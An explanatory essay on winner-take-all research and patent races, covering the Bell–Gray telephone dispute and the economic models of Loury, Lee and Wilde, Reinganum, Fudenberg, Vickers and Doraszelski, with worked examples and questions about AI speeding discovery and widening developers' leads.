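# Winner-take-all races in research and patenting, and whether AI strengthens them

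## What makes a research race winner-take-all

In a research race, several parties work toward the same discovery, and the order in which they finish affects what each receives. Companies race for patents and scientists for credit, and the runner-up has often done nearly the same work as the winner. Economists have built formal models of these races since the late 1970s, largely to find out whether racing leads to too much or too little research spending.

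In one of the closest finishes on record, the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech over a wire on February 14, 1876. Alexander Graham Bell, a speech teacher and amateur inventor, filed a patent application. Hours later Elisha Gray, a professional inventor, filed only a caveat, a formal notice that he had a basic concept and meant to develop it into a working device. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) reports that the commissioner of patents held that Gray had no right to an interference, the proceeding for deciding between rival claimants to an invention, because he had filed later in the day. Gray could still have forced one by filing a full application the next morning, but his lawyer and his financial backer advised against it, and he dropped the matter. The office granted Bell's patent on March 7, before any of his instruments had carried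 intelligible speech.

Gray gave up so easily because he thought the race was to build a multiplex telegraph, which would send many messages over one wire at the same time. Both men had set out to build one, and both expected it to make its inventor rich. Four months before the filings, Gray had written to his lawyer that the talking telegraph "has no commercial value at present". Bell won partly because he was early and partly because the one rival who could have contested the patent did not want it.

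How much the winner of a race takes depends on the law as well as on the invention. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) describes how American courts read Bell's patent as a monopoly over every form of telephone. The patent therefore covered telephones that used the improved transmitters of Thomas Edison and others, without which the telephone would not have been profitable. Other countries read the same claim more narrowly, and Britain's leading electrical journal called the American reading preposterous.

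Gray's side still got something. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, had acquired Gray's telephone patents along with Edison's and was running its own telephone business. Bell's company sued, and the two settled in 1879. Western Union left telephony, handed over its patents and kept what Beauchamp calls a minority stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, a trade-press history, puts that stake at 20 percent of Bell's telephone rentals for 17 years. Western Union probably got this money more because of its size, which had made Bell's executives nervous about suing at all, than because Gray had come second.

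A race is winner-take-all when the first to finish receives the whole prize, and winner-take-most when the first receives the largest share but later finishers keep something of value. The telephone race was winner-take-all at the Patent Office but became winner-take-most after litigation.

### Where the winner's reward comes from

Bell's reward came from a patent, the legal right to exclude others from using an invention for a fixed term. In exchange, the inventor publishes how it works. Bell's two main patents ran for 17 years each; the usual term now is 20 years from filing. A patent race is a research race whose prize is a patent.

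When two people make the same invention independently, most countries give the patent to the first to file. The United States gave it to the first to invent until 2013, and in Bell's day that rule encouraged people to put forward forgotten inventors. One claimant whom Beauchamp mentions said he had built a telephone in Wisconsin in 1851.

A patent binds people who never saw the winner's work. This matters because near ties seem to be common. In Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley goes through the steam engine, the telegraph, the light bulb and other famous inventions, and finds several people close to the same result in almost every case. He also cites a 1922 survey that listed 148 instances of simultaneous invention. A list like that cannot tell anyone what share of all inventions had a runner-up, and Lemley points to a more skeptical reading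 of the history. But his figures from the courts lean the same way: between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors and not against copiers. (People who get sued are hardly a random sample of people who invent things, so this too is only suggestive.)

The reward in science is instead priority, the credit given to whoever publishes a discovery first. Jobs, grants and prizes follow from that credit. Nobody can charge others for using a published theorem. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe science as an institution that treats knowledge as a public good and uses the rule of priority to get people to disclose what they find. A scientist can claim the credit only by publishing, which gives the result to everyone else, including rivals. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) contrasts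 science with the technological community, whose concern is the income that private parties can draw from a discovery. Scientists who come second often keep part of the credit, though a strict rule of priority would leave them with nothing.

The winner's third possible reward is a head start, which secrecy or early entry into a market can provide. Azoulay (2024), in lecture slides on the economics of science, contrasts the secrecy of technology with the openness of science. A firm that keeps its method secret can be the only seller until somebody else works the method out. A firm that enters a market early can sign up customers and learn from its mistakes before competitors arrive. Neither secrecy nor early entry gives the firm a right to stop the second finisher, and early entry alone can be worth very little. Western Union set up its telephone arm in 1878, a year after the Bell company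 began. It had soon overtaken Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago, according to Beauchamp, but the patent saved Bell.

Research races come closest to winner-take-all where a rule or an institution turns a small lead into a large and lasting difference in reward. Patents and credit for priority do this because they go to whoever finishes first, whatever the margin. In February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray and gained a right lasting 17 years, the same term a five-year lead would have brought. The value of a simple head start, by contrast, depends on its length. A week's lead is worth about a week, plus whatever the leader can make of that week.

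### What a second copy is worth

There is an economic reason for rewarding only the first finisher. Unlike ordinary goods, knowledge can be shared without being used up, which Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, takes as the starting point of the field. Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". Once one team has published a result, everyone can use it, so a second team that arrives at the same result adds nothing to the stock of knowledge.

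The losers' spending can therefore be a waste from society's point of view. The economics blog IPdigIT makes this its main criticism of patent races, since many contenders put money into the same target and only one gets paid. The winner's contribution also looks smaller than the prize. If the runner-up would have got there six months later, the winner gave the public the invention only six months early, but a patent pays for much longer than that. By this measure Bell gave the world the telephone a few hours early, though that understates his contribution because Gray had no plan to do much with it.

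The calculation also leaves out the race's effect on how fast inventors work. Hounshell reports that Bell began working faster as soon as he heard of Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874. Lemley bases a tentative defense of the patent system on this effect. He argues that fear of losing to a competitor, as well as hope of the reward, may motivate inventors or at least speed them up, but he grants that the historical support for this is far from uniform.

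A second result is often not an exact copy of the first. An experimental finding from one laboratory may be wrong, and a second team that reaches it independently provides a check that the first team could not. (A second proof of a theorem that already has a sound proof gives much less reassurance, though it may show why the theorem holds.) The second team may also have used a different method that turns out to be the useful one. James Watt's broad patents on the steam engine pushed other engineers toward designs that avoided them, and in Lemley's account one of those designs made steam engines practical. Amos Dolbear, a physicist at Tufts, used a different method for a telephone receiver, patenting one that worked by the electrical attraction between two plates, without a magnet. According to Broadband Breakfast, a federal court ruled in 1883 that it still infringed Bell's patent, and Dolbear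 had to stop making it.

Finally, a second finisher can add competition, which benefits customers even when the product is the same. *Telephomania* (John, 2005) recounts that Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's father-in-law and business partner, complained in the 1880s that the company charged too much and made itself hated. The market opened in 1894, when the second of the two main patents expired. Broadband Breakfast counts roughly 6,000 independent companies within a few years, many of them serving towns that Bell had passed over and charging less than Bell did.

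Adding competitors to a research race helps more when they try different approaches, because each one then raises the chance that somebody solves the problem. If they all follow one approach, the extra competitors mostly duplicate each other's work.

### Races and tournaments

In a race, strictly speaking, the first competitor to reach a fixed goal wins, whenever that happens. Patent races fit this definition. A tournament, such as an architectural competition with a closing date, has no fixed goal, and the best result by a set date wins.

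A race rewards the first competitor to finish, even if a later result is better. Lemley judges that Gray's telephone was in some ways better than Bell's, which would have counted in a tournament but did not help Gray in 1876. A tournament rewards the best result and gives no advantage for finishing early, and a competitor who is behind at the halfway point can still hope to do the best work by the end. Either kind of contest can be winner-take-all or leave something for the others.

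### Three claims about winning

People who call a field winner-take-all may mean that the first finisher takes nearly all of a single prize, that whoever wins one race tends to win the next, or that the leader's advantage widens over time.

Some of these claims can hold while others fail. If a laboratory beats the same rival to ten discoveries in a row, by one week each time, and gets all the credit for each, the first two claims hold but the third fails, because the lead is still a week. A lead can also widen without anyone taking the whole market, as when two firms' products grow steadily further apart in quality but both sell well.

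The telephone supports the first claim, at least in the United States, but provides little support for the other two. Other people invented the better transmitters, which were the next important inventions in telephony, and Bell's company controlled them through its patent and its settlement with Western Union. Its control of the market then weakened when the patents expired. By 1904, according to Broadband Breakfast, the independents ran 6,150 exchanges and Bell ran 1,514. Economic theory does not settle the matter in general either. Pollock reviews models in which one firm keeps extending its technological lead and others in which the lead keeps changing hands, and the outcome depends on the modeler's assumptions.

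The claim that leads widen is also ambiguous, because a lead can be measured in two ways. A time lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A capability lead is the difference or ratio between their abilities, by some measure, at the same date. Suppose a leader scores 10, 20, 80 and 640 on a test in four successive years, and a follower gets the same scores exactly one year later.

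| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Time lead | Capability lead (difference) | Capability lead (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1 year | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 1 year | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 640 | 80 | 1 year | 560 | 8 |

The time lead stays constant, while the capability lead grows whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If both parties had doubled their scores every year, the ratio would have stayed at 2 and the difference would still have grown. Two observers using different measures could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the leader was pulling away.

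AI raises two separate questions. The first is whether more of the reward goes to whoever finishes first when researchers use AI to make discoveries. The second is whether a developer's lead over the next developer grows when it uses AI to improve AI systems, and if so, whether it grows in time or only in capability.

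## Models in which no racer can get ahead

In the first generation of patent-race models, which economists built around 1980, research works rather like rolling dice. A lab that spends more rolls more often, and the first lab to roll a six gets the patent. Past rolls don't affect later ones, so a lab that has rolled for five years without a six has the same chance on its next roll as a lab that has just opened. This means no lab in these models is ever ahead.

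Assuming that no racer can get ahead is an odd way to describe most research, but it isolates one of the three claims about winning, that the first finisher takes nearly all of a single prize. With this assumption, economists could ask how hard labs will race for a prize only one can win, and whether they race harder than is good for everyone else.

### The basic model

Suppose n identical firms want the same patent. Each firm spends an amount x and gets a hazard rate h(x), which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.25 a year has about a 2 percent chance of success in the coming month, and would wait four years on average if it were working alone. More spending buys a higher hazard rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The patent is worth V on the day a firm wins it, the losers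 get nothing, and every firm discounts future money at a rate r per year.

Now take one firm and write a for the combined hazard of all its rivals. If the firms' luck is independent, the hazard that somebody succeeds is a + h(x), and the chance that the race is still open at time t is e^(−(a + h(x))t). If it is still open, the firm wins in the next instant with a probability proportional to h(x), and a prize won at that date is worth e^(−rt)V in today's money. Adding this up over all future dates gives the firm's expected winnings:

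Vh(x) / (a + h(x) + r)

Without r, this would be the prize V multiplied by the firm's share of the total hazard, so four equal firms would each expect a quarter of V. Including r reduces that amount because the prize comes later.

### Paying once or paying until somebody wins

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm make a single payment at the start, as if it were building a special-purpose laboratory. A firm that loses on the first day gets none of the money back. Its expected payoff is

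Vh(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, treated research more like a payroll. The firm may pay a fixed cost F to enter, and then it spends x per year until somebody succeeds, at which point everyone stops. The expected payoff becomes

(Vh(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

This change reverses one of Loury's main results. When another rival joins, each firm spends less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's.

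In Loury's model, a firm keeps adding money until the last dollar brings in one dollar of expected winnings. Writing h′ for the extra hazard that one more dollar buys, that happens where

Vh′(a + r) / (a + h + r)² = 1

A new rival raises a, which lowers the left side as long as the firm's own hazard is smaller than a + r. This is always true when the firm has at least one equal rival. Each dollar the firm spends then adds less to its expected reward, so it spends less. The new rival doesn't change the firm's expected cost, because the firm pays the full amount however soon the race ends. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains that Loury's model differs from Lee and Wilde's because a new rival lowers a firm's expected reward in both, but lowers its expected cost only in Lee and Wilde's.

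Lower costs alone would not explain why firms speed up. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), an Oxford doctoral thesis, gives a neater explanation. A firm that succeeds today collects the prize but gives up its place in a race it might have won later anyway, so it raises its effort until the marginal cost equals the prize minus the value of that place. A new rival lowers the value of the place without changing the prize, so the firm gains more from winning now.

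Suppose the prize is worth $30 million, the discount rate is 5 percent, and a hazard of h costs $50 million times h², which the labs pay either once or every year. The table shows the result when no lab can do better by changing its own spending.

| When labs pay | Number of labs | Hazard per lab, per year | Expected total bill per lab | Expected wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
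| Once, at the start | 2 | 0.27 | $3.7 million | 1.8 years |
| Once, at the start | 4 | 0.23 | $2.7 million | 1.1 years |
| Every year until somebody succeeds | 2 | 0.21 | $5.3 million | 2.3 years |
| Every year until somebody succeeds | 4 | 0.26 | $3.2 million | 1.0 year |

The results of the two models conflict less than they seem to. In the model where labs pay every year, having four labs instead of two makes each lab spend more per year but for a much shorter time, so its expected total spending falls. Vickers warns against comparing the two results directly because one concerns a lump sum and the other a yearly rate. In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more labs, given a fairly mild condition on how strongly the labs react to each other.

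Reinganum argues for running costs because firms can and would stop work once a rival has the patent. Real research has both upfront and running costs. Vickers also wrote a model with both, in which firms pay for laboratories at the outset and researchers until the race ends, but could not determine from it the effect of adding a rival.

In Reinganum's model, firms can change their effort over time. Each firm works harder as a final deadline approaches. Each also works harder when it has more rivals, provided the winner's patent keeps out all imitators. Vickers found that the rising effort came partly from the deadline and partly from the odd assumption that firms discount their research costs but not the prize. When Vickers discounted both and moved the deadline to infinity, effort became constant and matched a special case of Lee and Wilde's much simpler model. This makes sense if past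 research doesn't affect a firm's chance of future success, because each firm's situation then stays the same until someone wins.

### How far behind the second finisher is

If n firms each have hazard h, the total hazard is nh, so the first success comes after 1/(nh) years on average. The remaining firms' earlier work has brought them no closer to success, so if they carry on, they are in effect starting a new race among n − 1 firms. The next success comes 1/((n − 1)h) years later on average.

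Take four labs, each with a hazard of 0.25 a year. The first success is due after one year, and the second 1.33 years after that. The average hides a wide spread. There is a 6 percent chance that the second lab finishes within a month of the first, and a 22 percent chance that it takes more than two further years. (Whether it would really carry on depends on the prize. A firm that has lost a patent race has little reason to, while a scientist might still get a paper out of it.)

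Suppose better tools raise every lab's hazard tenfold, to 2.5 a year. Both intervals shrink tenfold, so on average the first success comes after about five weeks and the second about seven weeks later. The chance that the two come within a month of each other rises from 6 percent to 47 percent. Each lab still has a one-in-four chance of winning, and a winner-take-all rule still gives the first lab the whole prize and the second nothing, even though the average gap between them has fallen from sixteen months to seven weeks.

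Meanwhile the winner's contribution, the time it saves the public, shrinks as well. As a share of the discovery's value, it comes to

r / (r + (n − 1)h)

With four labs and a discount rate of 5 percent, the winner contributes about 6 percent of the value at the original speed and 0.7 percent after the tenfold speed-up.

These shares are too low for discoveries that lose their value quickly. A vaccine that arrives sixteen months late in an epidemic may come too late for most of the people it could have saved, and a 5 percent discount rate does not capture that. The formulas also assume that the labs' luck is independent. If all four labs use the same method, they may all finish at nearly the same time if it works, or all fail if it doesn't. Vickers studied races in which the firms' luck is partly shared and found that fewer firms stay in the competition as the shared part grows.

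### Too much research or too little

A firm deciding whether to spend another dollar on research counts the whole prize as its gain from winning. Much of that gain comes at the expense of the other firms, which might otherwise have won the prize, and the firm has no reason to care about their loss. Racing can therefore produce too much research.

But the prize may be smaller than the discovery's total value to society. Customers often pay less for a product than it is worth to them, and other inventors learn from it for free. A firm has no reason to care about benefits it cannot charge for, so this effect alone would lead it to do too little research.

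Loury's model allows a direct comparison of the two forces. Let W be the value of the discovery to everybody, including the winner. One more dollar of spending by one firm raises that firm's expected winnings by Vh′(a + r)/(a + h + r)². The same dollar raises the expected value to society by Wh′r/(a + h + r)², because society gains only from getting the discovery sooner and does not mind who makes it. Most of the two expressions cancels. For a given number of firms, each does too much research when

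W / V < 1 + a / r

and too little when W/V is larger than that.

Loury showed that when the prize equals the full value of the discovery (W/V = 1), any firm with a rival overspends. In the $30 million example with four labs that pay at the start, a planner who wanted the most value after costs would give each lab a hazard of 0.09, instead of the 0.23 they choose when racing. The first success would then take 2.8 years on average. Racing brings it forward by about 1.7 years, which is worth $2.1 million at this discount rate, but the labs spend an extra $9.2 million.

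When the prize V is smaller than the discovery's full value W, whether there is too much or too little research depends on how soon rivals would make the discovery. A firm with no rivals does too little research whenever W is larger than V. With four labs, each with a hazard of 0.25 a year, there is too little research only if the discovery is worth more than 16 times the prize. After the tenfold speed-up, that threshold rises to 151 times the prize. If the problem is so hard that each lab has a hazard of only 0.01 a year, the threshold is 1.6 times. Overspending is therefore most likely on problems that several labs are about to solve anyway, and underspending is most likely on problems that no lab is likely to solve soon.

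In Lee and Wilde's version, firms pay running costs until one of them wins, so a win benefits the rivals in one way, by letting them stop paying. This benefit doesn't change the conclusion when W equals V, because a firm that is still racing must expect more from the race than it is paying. Lee and Wilde list four main conclusions of Loury's and find that two of them depend on when firms pay. These are that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, and that firms work below their most efficient scale. The other two, that each firm overspends and that too many firms enter, don't depend on it.

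Too many firms enter because each newcomer considers its own expected profit and ignores how much it reduces everyone else's. In Loury's model, firms keep entering until expected profit is zero. Economists use the term rent dissipation when rivals spend part or all of the prize's value competing for it. In the simplest case, from *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a firm's hazard is proportional to its spending and firms are very patient, so the race becomes a lottery in which each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize, four spend three quarters, and a hundred spend 99 percent.

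Overspending can occur even without the dice-rolling assumption. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) lets each firm choose any probability distribution over breakthrough dates, with a cost attached to each distribution. Competing firms are at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as they would be under a planner who had to give them all the same distribution. The proof assumes that the prize equals the full value of the discovery, so the result covers the harm that firms do to each other but leaves out any benefit that they cannot charge for.

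Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the best level for society, and that firms may research too fast and take too few risks. The claim about speed has held up better than the one about risk. In one later model that Pollock reviews, firms take too many risks, and in another, whether they take too many or too few depends on how lopsided the possible returns are.

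The economist Yoram Barzel, whom Pollock quotes, had already described both forces in 1968. He wrote that inventors who cannot collect the full benefit may do too little, and that competition for priority can bring inventions into use too early. The patent-race models added a way to work out which force is stronger, given values for the prize, the hazards and the discount rate.

Actual values are hard to find. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) estimates that the social return on cheaper production methods at US public companies is 1.14 times the private return, excluding what other firms learn from them. It also estimates that a dollar of research costs society $1.20, because the labor and capital would have been useful elsewhere. Based on these two figures alone, there would be slightly too much research, so the argument that there is too little depends on the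 knowledge that passes to other firms.

By contrast, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) conclude in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that AI companies invest too little. They studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. A company that releases a better model takes revenue from its rivals, but it also gives its customers value that they do not pay for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies underinvest because they estimate that the revenue taken from rivals is only about three quarters of that unpaid value. Their calculation holds the companies' strategies fixed and relies on a standard but restrictive model of how customers choose. The market is also some way from a patent race in which the winner takes everything, since ten model versions share 88 percent of the revenue in a typical week.

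### Faster but never ahead

A lab in these models can be faster than its rivals, but it cannot build up a lead. Its chance of winning is its own hazard divided by the total, so if only one of the four labs gets the tenfold speed-up, its chance rises from 25 percent to 77 percent. If a year goes by without a success, its chance is still 77 percent. If the other three labs then get the same tools, each lab's chance immediately returns to 25 percent, because the fast lab's year of extra work gives it no advantage.

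The models therefore cannot show whether rivals give up when one firm leads, or whether a firm that has fallen behind can catch up. They also include only one race, so they cannot show the winner's chances in the next. Reinganum's firms accumulate knowledge, but their effort depends only on the date, not on how much they know. Whitmeyer's firms choose all their chances at the outset, so they cannot react to a rival's progress either. Vickers, who used several of these models as building blocks, remarks that properly speaking "they are not models of races", because past effort matters in a race.

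In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski 2003), a firm's hazard rate has two parts, one for its current work and one for the knowledge it has built up. If the weight on past knowledge is zero, the hazard rate is the same as in Reinganum's model. With any positive weight, a firm that has done more work has a better chance of success today than an equally funded newcomer, so a firm can get ahead.

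## Models in which a lead can be held or lost

When past work counts toward success, a firm that has fallen behind must decide whether to keep spending. In some models it quits at once, even if it is only a day behind. In others it works harder than the leader, or overtakes it by luck. The outcome depends on what the firms can see of each other and on how research turns into progress.

### How a one-day lead can end a race

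*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that a tiny head start decides. Two firms do the same research, and one starts slightly earlier. A firm's hazard rate, its chance of succeeding at any moment given that it hasn't yet, depends only on how long it has been working, so neither firm can catch up by spending more. Each sees exactly what the other is doing, and a firm that stops cannot come back. One firm working alone would expect to profit from the patent, but if both carry on until one succeeds, both expect to lose money.

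Suppose a lab must spend three years building equipment, during which it cannot succeed, and then has a hazard rate of success of 0.5 a year. It spends $5 million a year in both phases, the patent is worth $30 million, and nobody discounts the future. A lab working alone would spend $15 million on equipment and an average of $10 million on two years of searching, leaving an expected profit of $5 million. If two labs stay in the race, each has a 50% chance of winning the patent, so its expected revenue is $15 million. The search now takes only a year on average, so each lab spends $15 million on equipment and about $5 million on searching, for an expected loss of $5 million.

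Now suppose lab A starts one day before lab B. After about a year, A has only $15 million of expected costs left, so finishing is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. B is then a few days short of the same point, and continuing to the end would lose it about $40,000 on average. The loss is small, but B quits because it knows that A will stay, which leaves no chance of a gain to offset it. Both labs can work this out in advance, so B knows that its first $5 million would be wasted, and it never starts.

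This is preemption, in which the leader's position makes rivals give up before the race is finished. B gives up even though it would have won 49.9 percent of the time if both labs had stayed in. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a follower needs some hope of becoming the favorite to stay in such a race, and that a decent chance of winning from behind is not enough.

The result depends on what threats a firm can make. If B announced that it would stay in whatever happened, and A believed it, A would quit and leave the race to B. The model excludes such threats by assuming that firms cannot bind themselves in advance and always choose the most profitable action from their current position. A lab with a ten-year research contract that it could not cancel would violate that assumption. The result also depends on the size of the prize. With a patent worth $50 million, each lab would expect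 to make $5 million, and B would stay in.

### How a follower gets in front

Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model so that the follower could leapfrog, moving ahead without first drawing level. One change split the research into a preliminary invention and the work of making it patentable.

Suppose the second stage works like the search above, with a hazard of 0.5 and a cost of $5 million a year, while the first stage has a hazard of 0.4 and costs $6 million a year. A lab alone in the second stage can expect to make $20 million from there, while two labs in it can expect $10 million each. If lab A reaches the second stage first, lab B has a 0.4 hazard of reaching a position worth $10 million. That is an expected gain of $4 million a year, less than the $6 million B would pay, so B quits. While both labs are in the first stage, each expects to gain $8 million a year, because whichever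 finishes first will have the second stage to itself once the other quits. Both therefore stay, although neither could make a profit if both always carried on to the end.

In this example the hazards are constant within each stage, so an early start gives no advantage until somebody makes the preliminary invention. Fudenberg and colleagues also let the first-stage hazard rise with experience. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower then quits at the start, races for a limited time, or stays in unless the leader passes the first stage too early. Sometimes the leader quits because the follower has had an early success.

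The other change was that each firm learns what its rival did only at the end of each period. In this version research takes a fixed number of steps, with no luck involved. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

In a hypothetical race for a patent worth $30 million, the leader has one step to go and the follower has two. A firm can take one step for $2 million or sprint, taking two at once, for $6 million. If the leader always took the single step, the follower would sprint and have an even chance of winning. The follower would give up if the leader always sprinted, but then the leader would have no reason to sprint. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. By my calculation, neither can gain by changing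 its strategy when the leader takes the single step 40 percent of the time and the follower sprints 27 percent of the time.

The follower's expected profit is zero, so on average it loses nothing by trying. A follower two or more steps behind cannot catch up before the leader finds out, so it drops out.

### Why the laggard slows down

Firms can also respond to a gap by adjusting their effort. Vickers analyzed a race in which the first lab to complete a given number of stages wins a prize worth 1. A lab's effort x is its hazard rate for completing its current stage, and it costs x²/2 per unit of time. There is no discounting. With these costs, each lab sets its effort equal to the amount it would gain by completing its current stage.

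Such a race is solved by working backward from the end. Let v be a lab's expected payoff when both labs have one stage left. Winning raises this to 1, so the lab's effort, x, is 1 − v. Each lab wins half the time and spends x/4 on average before the race ends, so v = 1/2 − (1 − v)/4. This gives v = 1/3 and an effort of 2/3.

One step earlier, the leader has one stage left and the follower two. If the follower completes a stage, it only draws level, a position the previous calculation valued at 1/3. Solving for both labs together gives the follower's current position a value of 0.083 and the leader's a value of 0.622. The follower would therefore gain 0.25 from its next success and the leader 0.378, so the leader works about one and a half times as hard. The follower is discouraged because its next success would only lead to another contest, which it may lose after further effort.

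| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 77% |
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |

A leader with one stage left reduces its effort as its rival falls further behind. When the follower has three stages left, the two labs' combined effort is less than a fifth of what it is when both have one stage left. A large lead therefore makes it more certain which lab will win, but it also delays the discovery.

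Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a race where only the gap between the competitors matters: the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In a race with two stages, Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader does more research and that both firms speed up if the follower catches up. (A laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the Harris and Vickers predictions only limited support.)

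In a race without luck, the trailing player is completely discouraged. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two players who take turns moving toward a finishing line, as far as they are willing to pay for. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects play only in the opening stage, if at all, when a player may dash to get safely ahead.

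In that model, a player can be safely ahead even when it is farther from the finish line than its rival, because it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. In one of Vickers's examples, a player must quadruple its spending rate to double its speed. If both players are equally patient, one that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the line and still win. The rival does not move because it knows that the other player would outdo any effort worth making.

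### When the follower works harder

Doraszelski reached the opposite result about effort by letting knowledge build up continuously. Written out, the two-part hazard rate in that model is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort, z is its stock of knowledge, and λ and γ are the weights on each. The exponent ψ sets the returns to knowledge. If ψ is 1, every unit of knowledge adds equally to the hazard rate. If it is below 1, each unit adds less than the one before, and if it is above 1, each adds more. Knowledge can also fade over time, as when researchers leave.

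A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little research today, so it can spend less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. The follower has less knowledge to rely on, so it outspends the leader throughout the race when ψ is 1 or less. When ψ is above 1, a follower with little knowledge may at first spend less than the leader, because the leader gains more from each addition to its stock. The follower starts to outspend the leader once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

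Doraszelski solved the model on a computer for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. With ψ equal to 1, the follower always spent more and the knowledge gap always closed. With ψ equal to 2, the follower spent more at every point in only 13 percent of the combinations. The gap still closed at every point in 68 percent of them, partly because the leader loses more knowledge to fading than the follower does.

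The leader is more likely to win the race overall, even though the follower would eventually catch up in knowledge. In one example with ψ equal to 1, the leader starts with 1.5 times the stock of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The follower wins 14 percent of the races that end almost immediately and 28 percent of all races. The leader lets its rival catch up because easing off only slightly reduces its own chance of winning.

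Doraszelski's results differ from those of the multistage models largely because a single success can take a laggard further. In Vickers's race, a lab that is two stages behind has to succeed twice to draw level. In most versions of Doraszelski's model, a firm with almost no knowledge could make the whole discovery at any moment. Doraszelski also adds current effort to past knowledge, so a firm with enough knowledge could win while doing no further research. If knowledge helped only when combined with current work, the leader would get more from each hour of research and would have more reason to keep working. Doraszelski accepts that this would shift the result back toward the leader.

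Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome as a case in which the laggard was not discouraged. Celera Genomics, a private company, entered in 1998 well behind the public Human Genome Project and completed a draft in 2000. Meanwhile, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, so both sides sped up.

### Incumbents and entrants

A firm that already sells a product in the market has a reason to want the next patent less than a newcomer does, because a better product would replace profits the firm already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect and credit it to Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

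Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the established firm, or incumbent, loses more from a newcomer's entry than the newcomer gains, because competition lowers the firms' combined profits. Vickers sets out their argument as an auction for a patent that would let a newcomer into the market. Suppose a monopolist would earn $36 million, and two competing firms would earn $16 million each. The newcomer will bid up to $16 million. The incumbent will bid up to $20 million, the profit it would lose by sharing the market. The incumbent therefore wins the auction, and it may not use the patent.

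This defense gets expensive when there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the newcomer in, the incumbent has to pay for both, at $16 million each, and so spends $32 million to protect $20 million.

Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which the date of discovery is uncertain. An incumbent that does slightly less research lowers its chance of winning, but it also prolongs the expected life of its old product. This replacement effect favors the entrant only slightly in the earlier example of two labs that pay every year while racing for a $30 million prize. If one lab is an incumbent that earns $1 million a year from a product the invention would make worthless, it chooses a hazard of 0.19 and the entrant chooses 0.21, so the entrant wins 52 percent of the time.

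The two arguments differ because uncertainty lets the incumbent delay the invention by holding back on research. In the auction, somebody gets the patent whether or not the incumbent bids, so the incumbent cannot save its old profits by staying out. The size of the invention also matters. If it is so good that the winner will have the market to itself, the entrant stands to gain a full monopoly, so the incumbent no longer has more at stake than the entrant. For a smaller improvement, the incumbent's fear of competition can outweigh the replacement effect even when discovery is uncertain.

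Reinganum attributed the disagreement to uncertainty, but Vickers thinks this overstates its role. Gilbert and Newbery's auction has the same outcome as a contest in which the incumbent commits to its spending first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery later constructed a case with simultaneous choices and no uncertainty in which the entrant was more likely to win. An incumbent that could commit first might also keep a rival out of an uncertain race. An incumbent's success therefore depends on its ability to commit as well as on the uncertainty of research.

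### One race after another

When one patent race follows another, the result of each changes what the firms stand to gain from the next. Vickers modeled two firms that bid for a series of patents, each for a cheaper way of making the same product. In the model, whether one firm keeps winning depends on how strongly the two compete for customers between races.

Say the leader can make a unit for $9 and the follower for $10, and the next patent would let whichever firm wins it make a unit for $8. Customers would buy 20 units if the product were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If the firms compete on price, the cheaper producer takes the whole market at just under its rival's cost. The leader would earn $20 with the new patent, the follower would earn $11 with it, and either would earn nothing without it. The leader therefore outbids the follower, and its cost advantage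 grows from $1 to $2.

If the firms instead choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, both stay in business. The patent is then worth $10.67 to the leader and $11.67 to the follower, so the follower wins it and takes the lead. Vickers found that over a series of modest inventions, the lead can pass back and forth in this way, while price competition makes one firm increasingly dominant. Intense competition for customers can therefore reduce competition in the long run.

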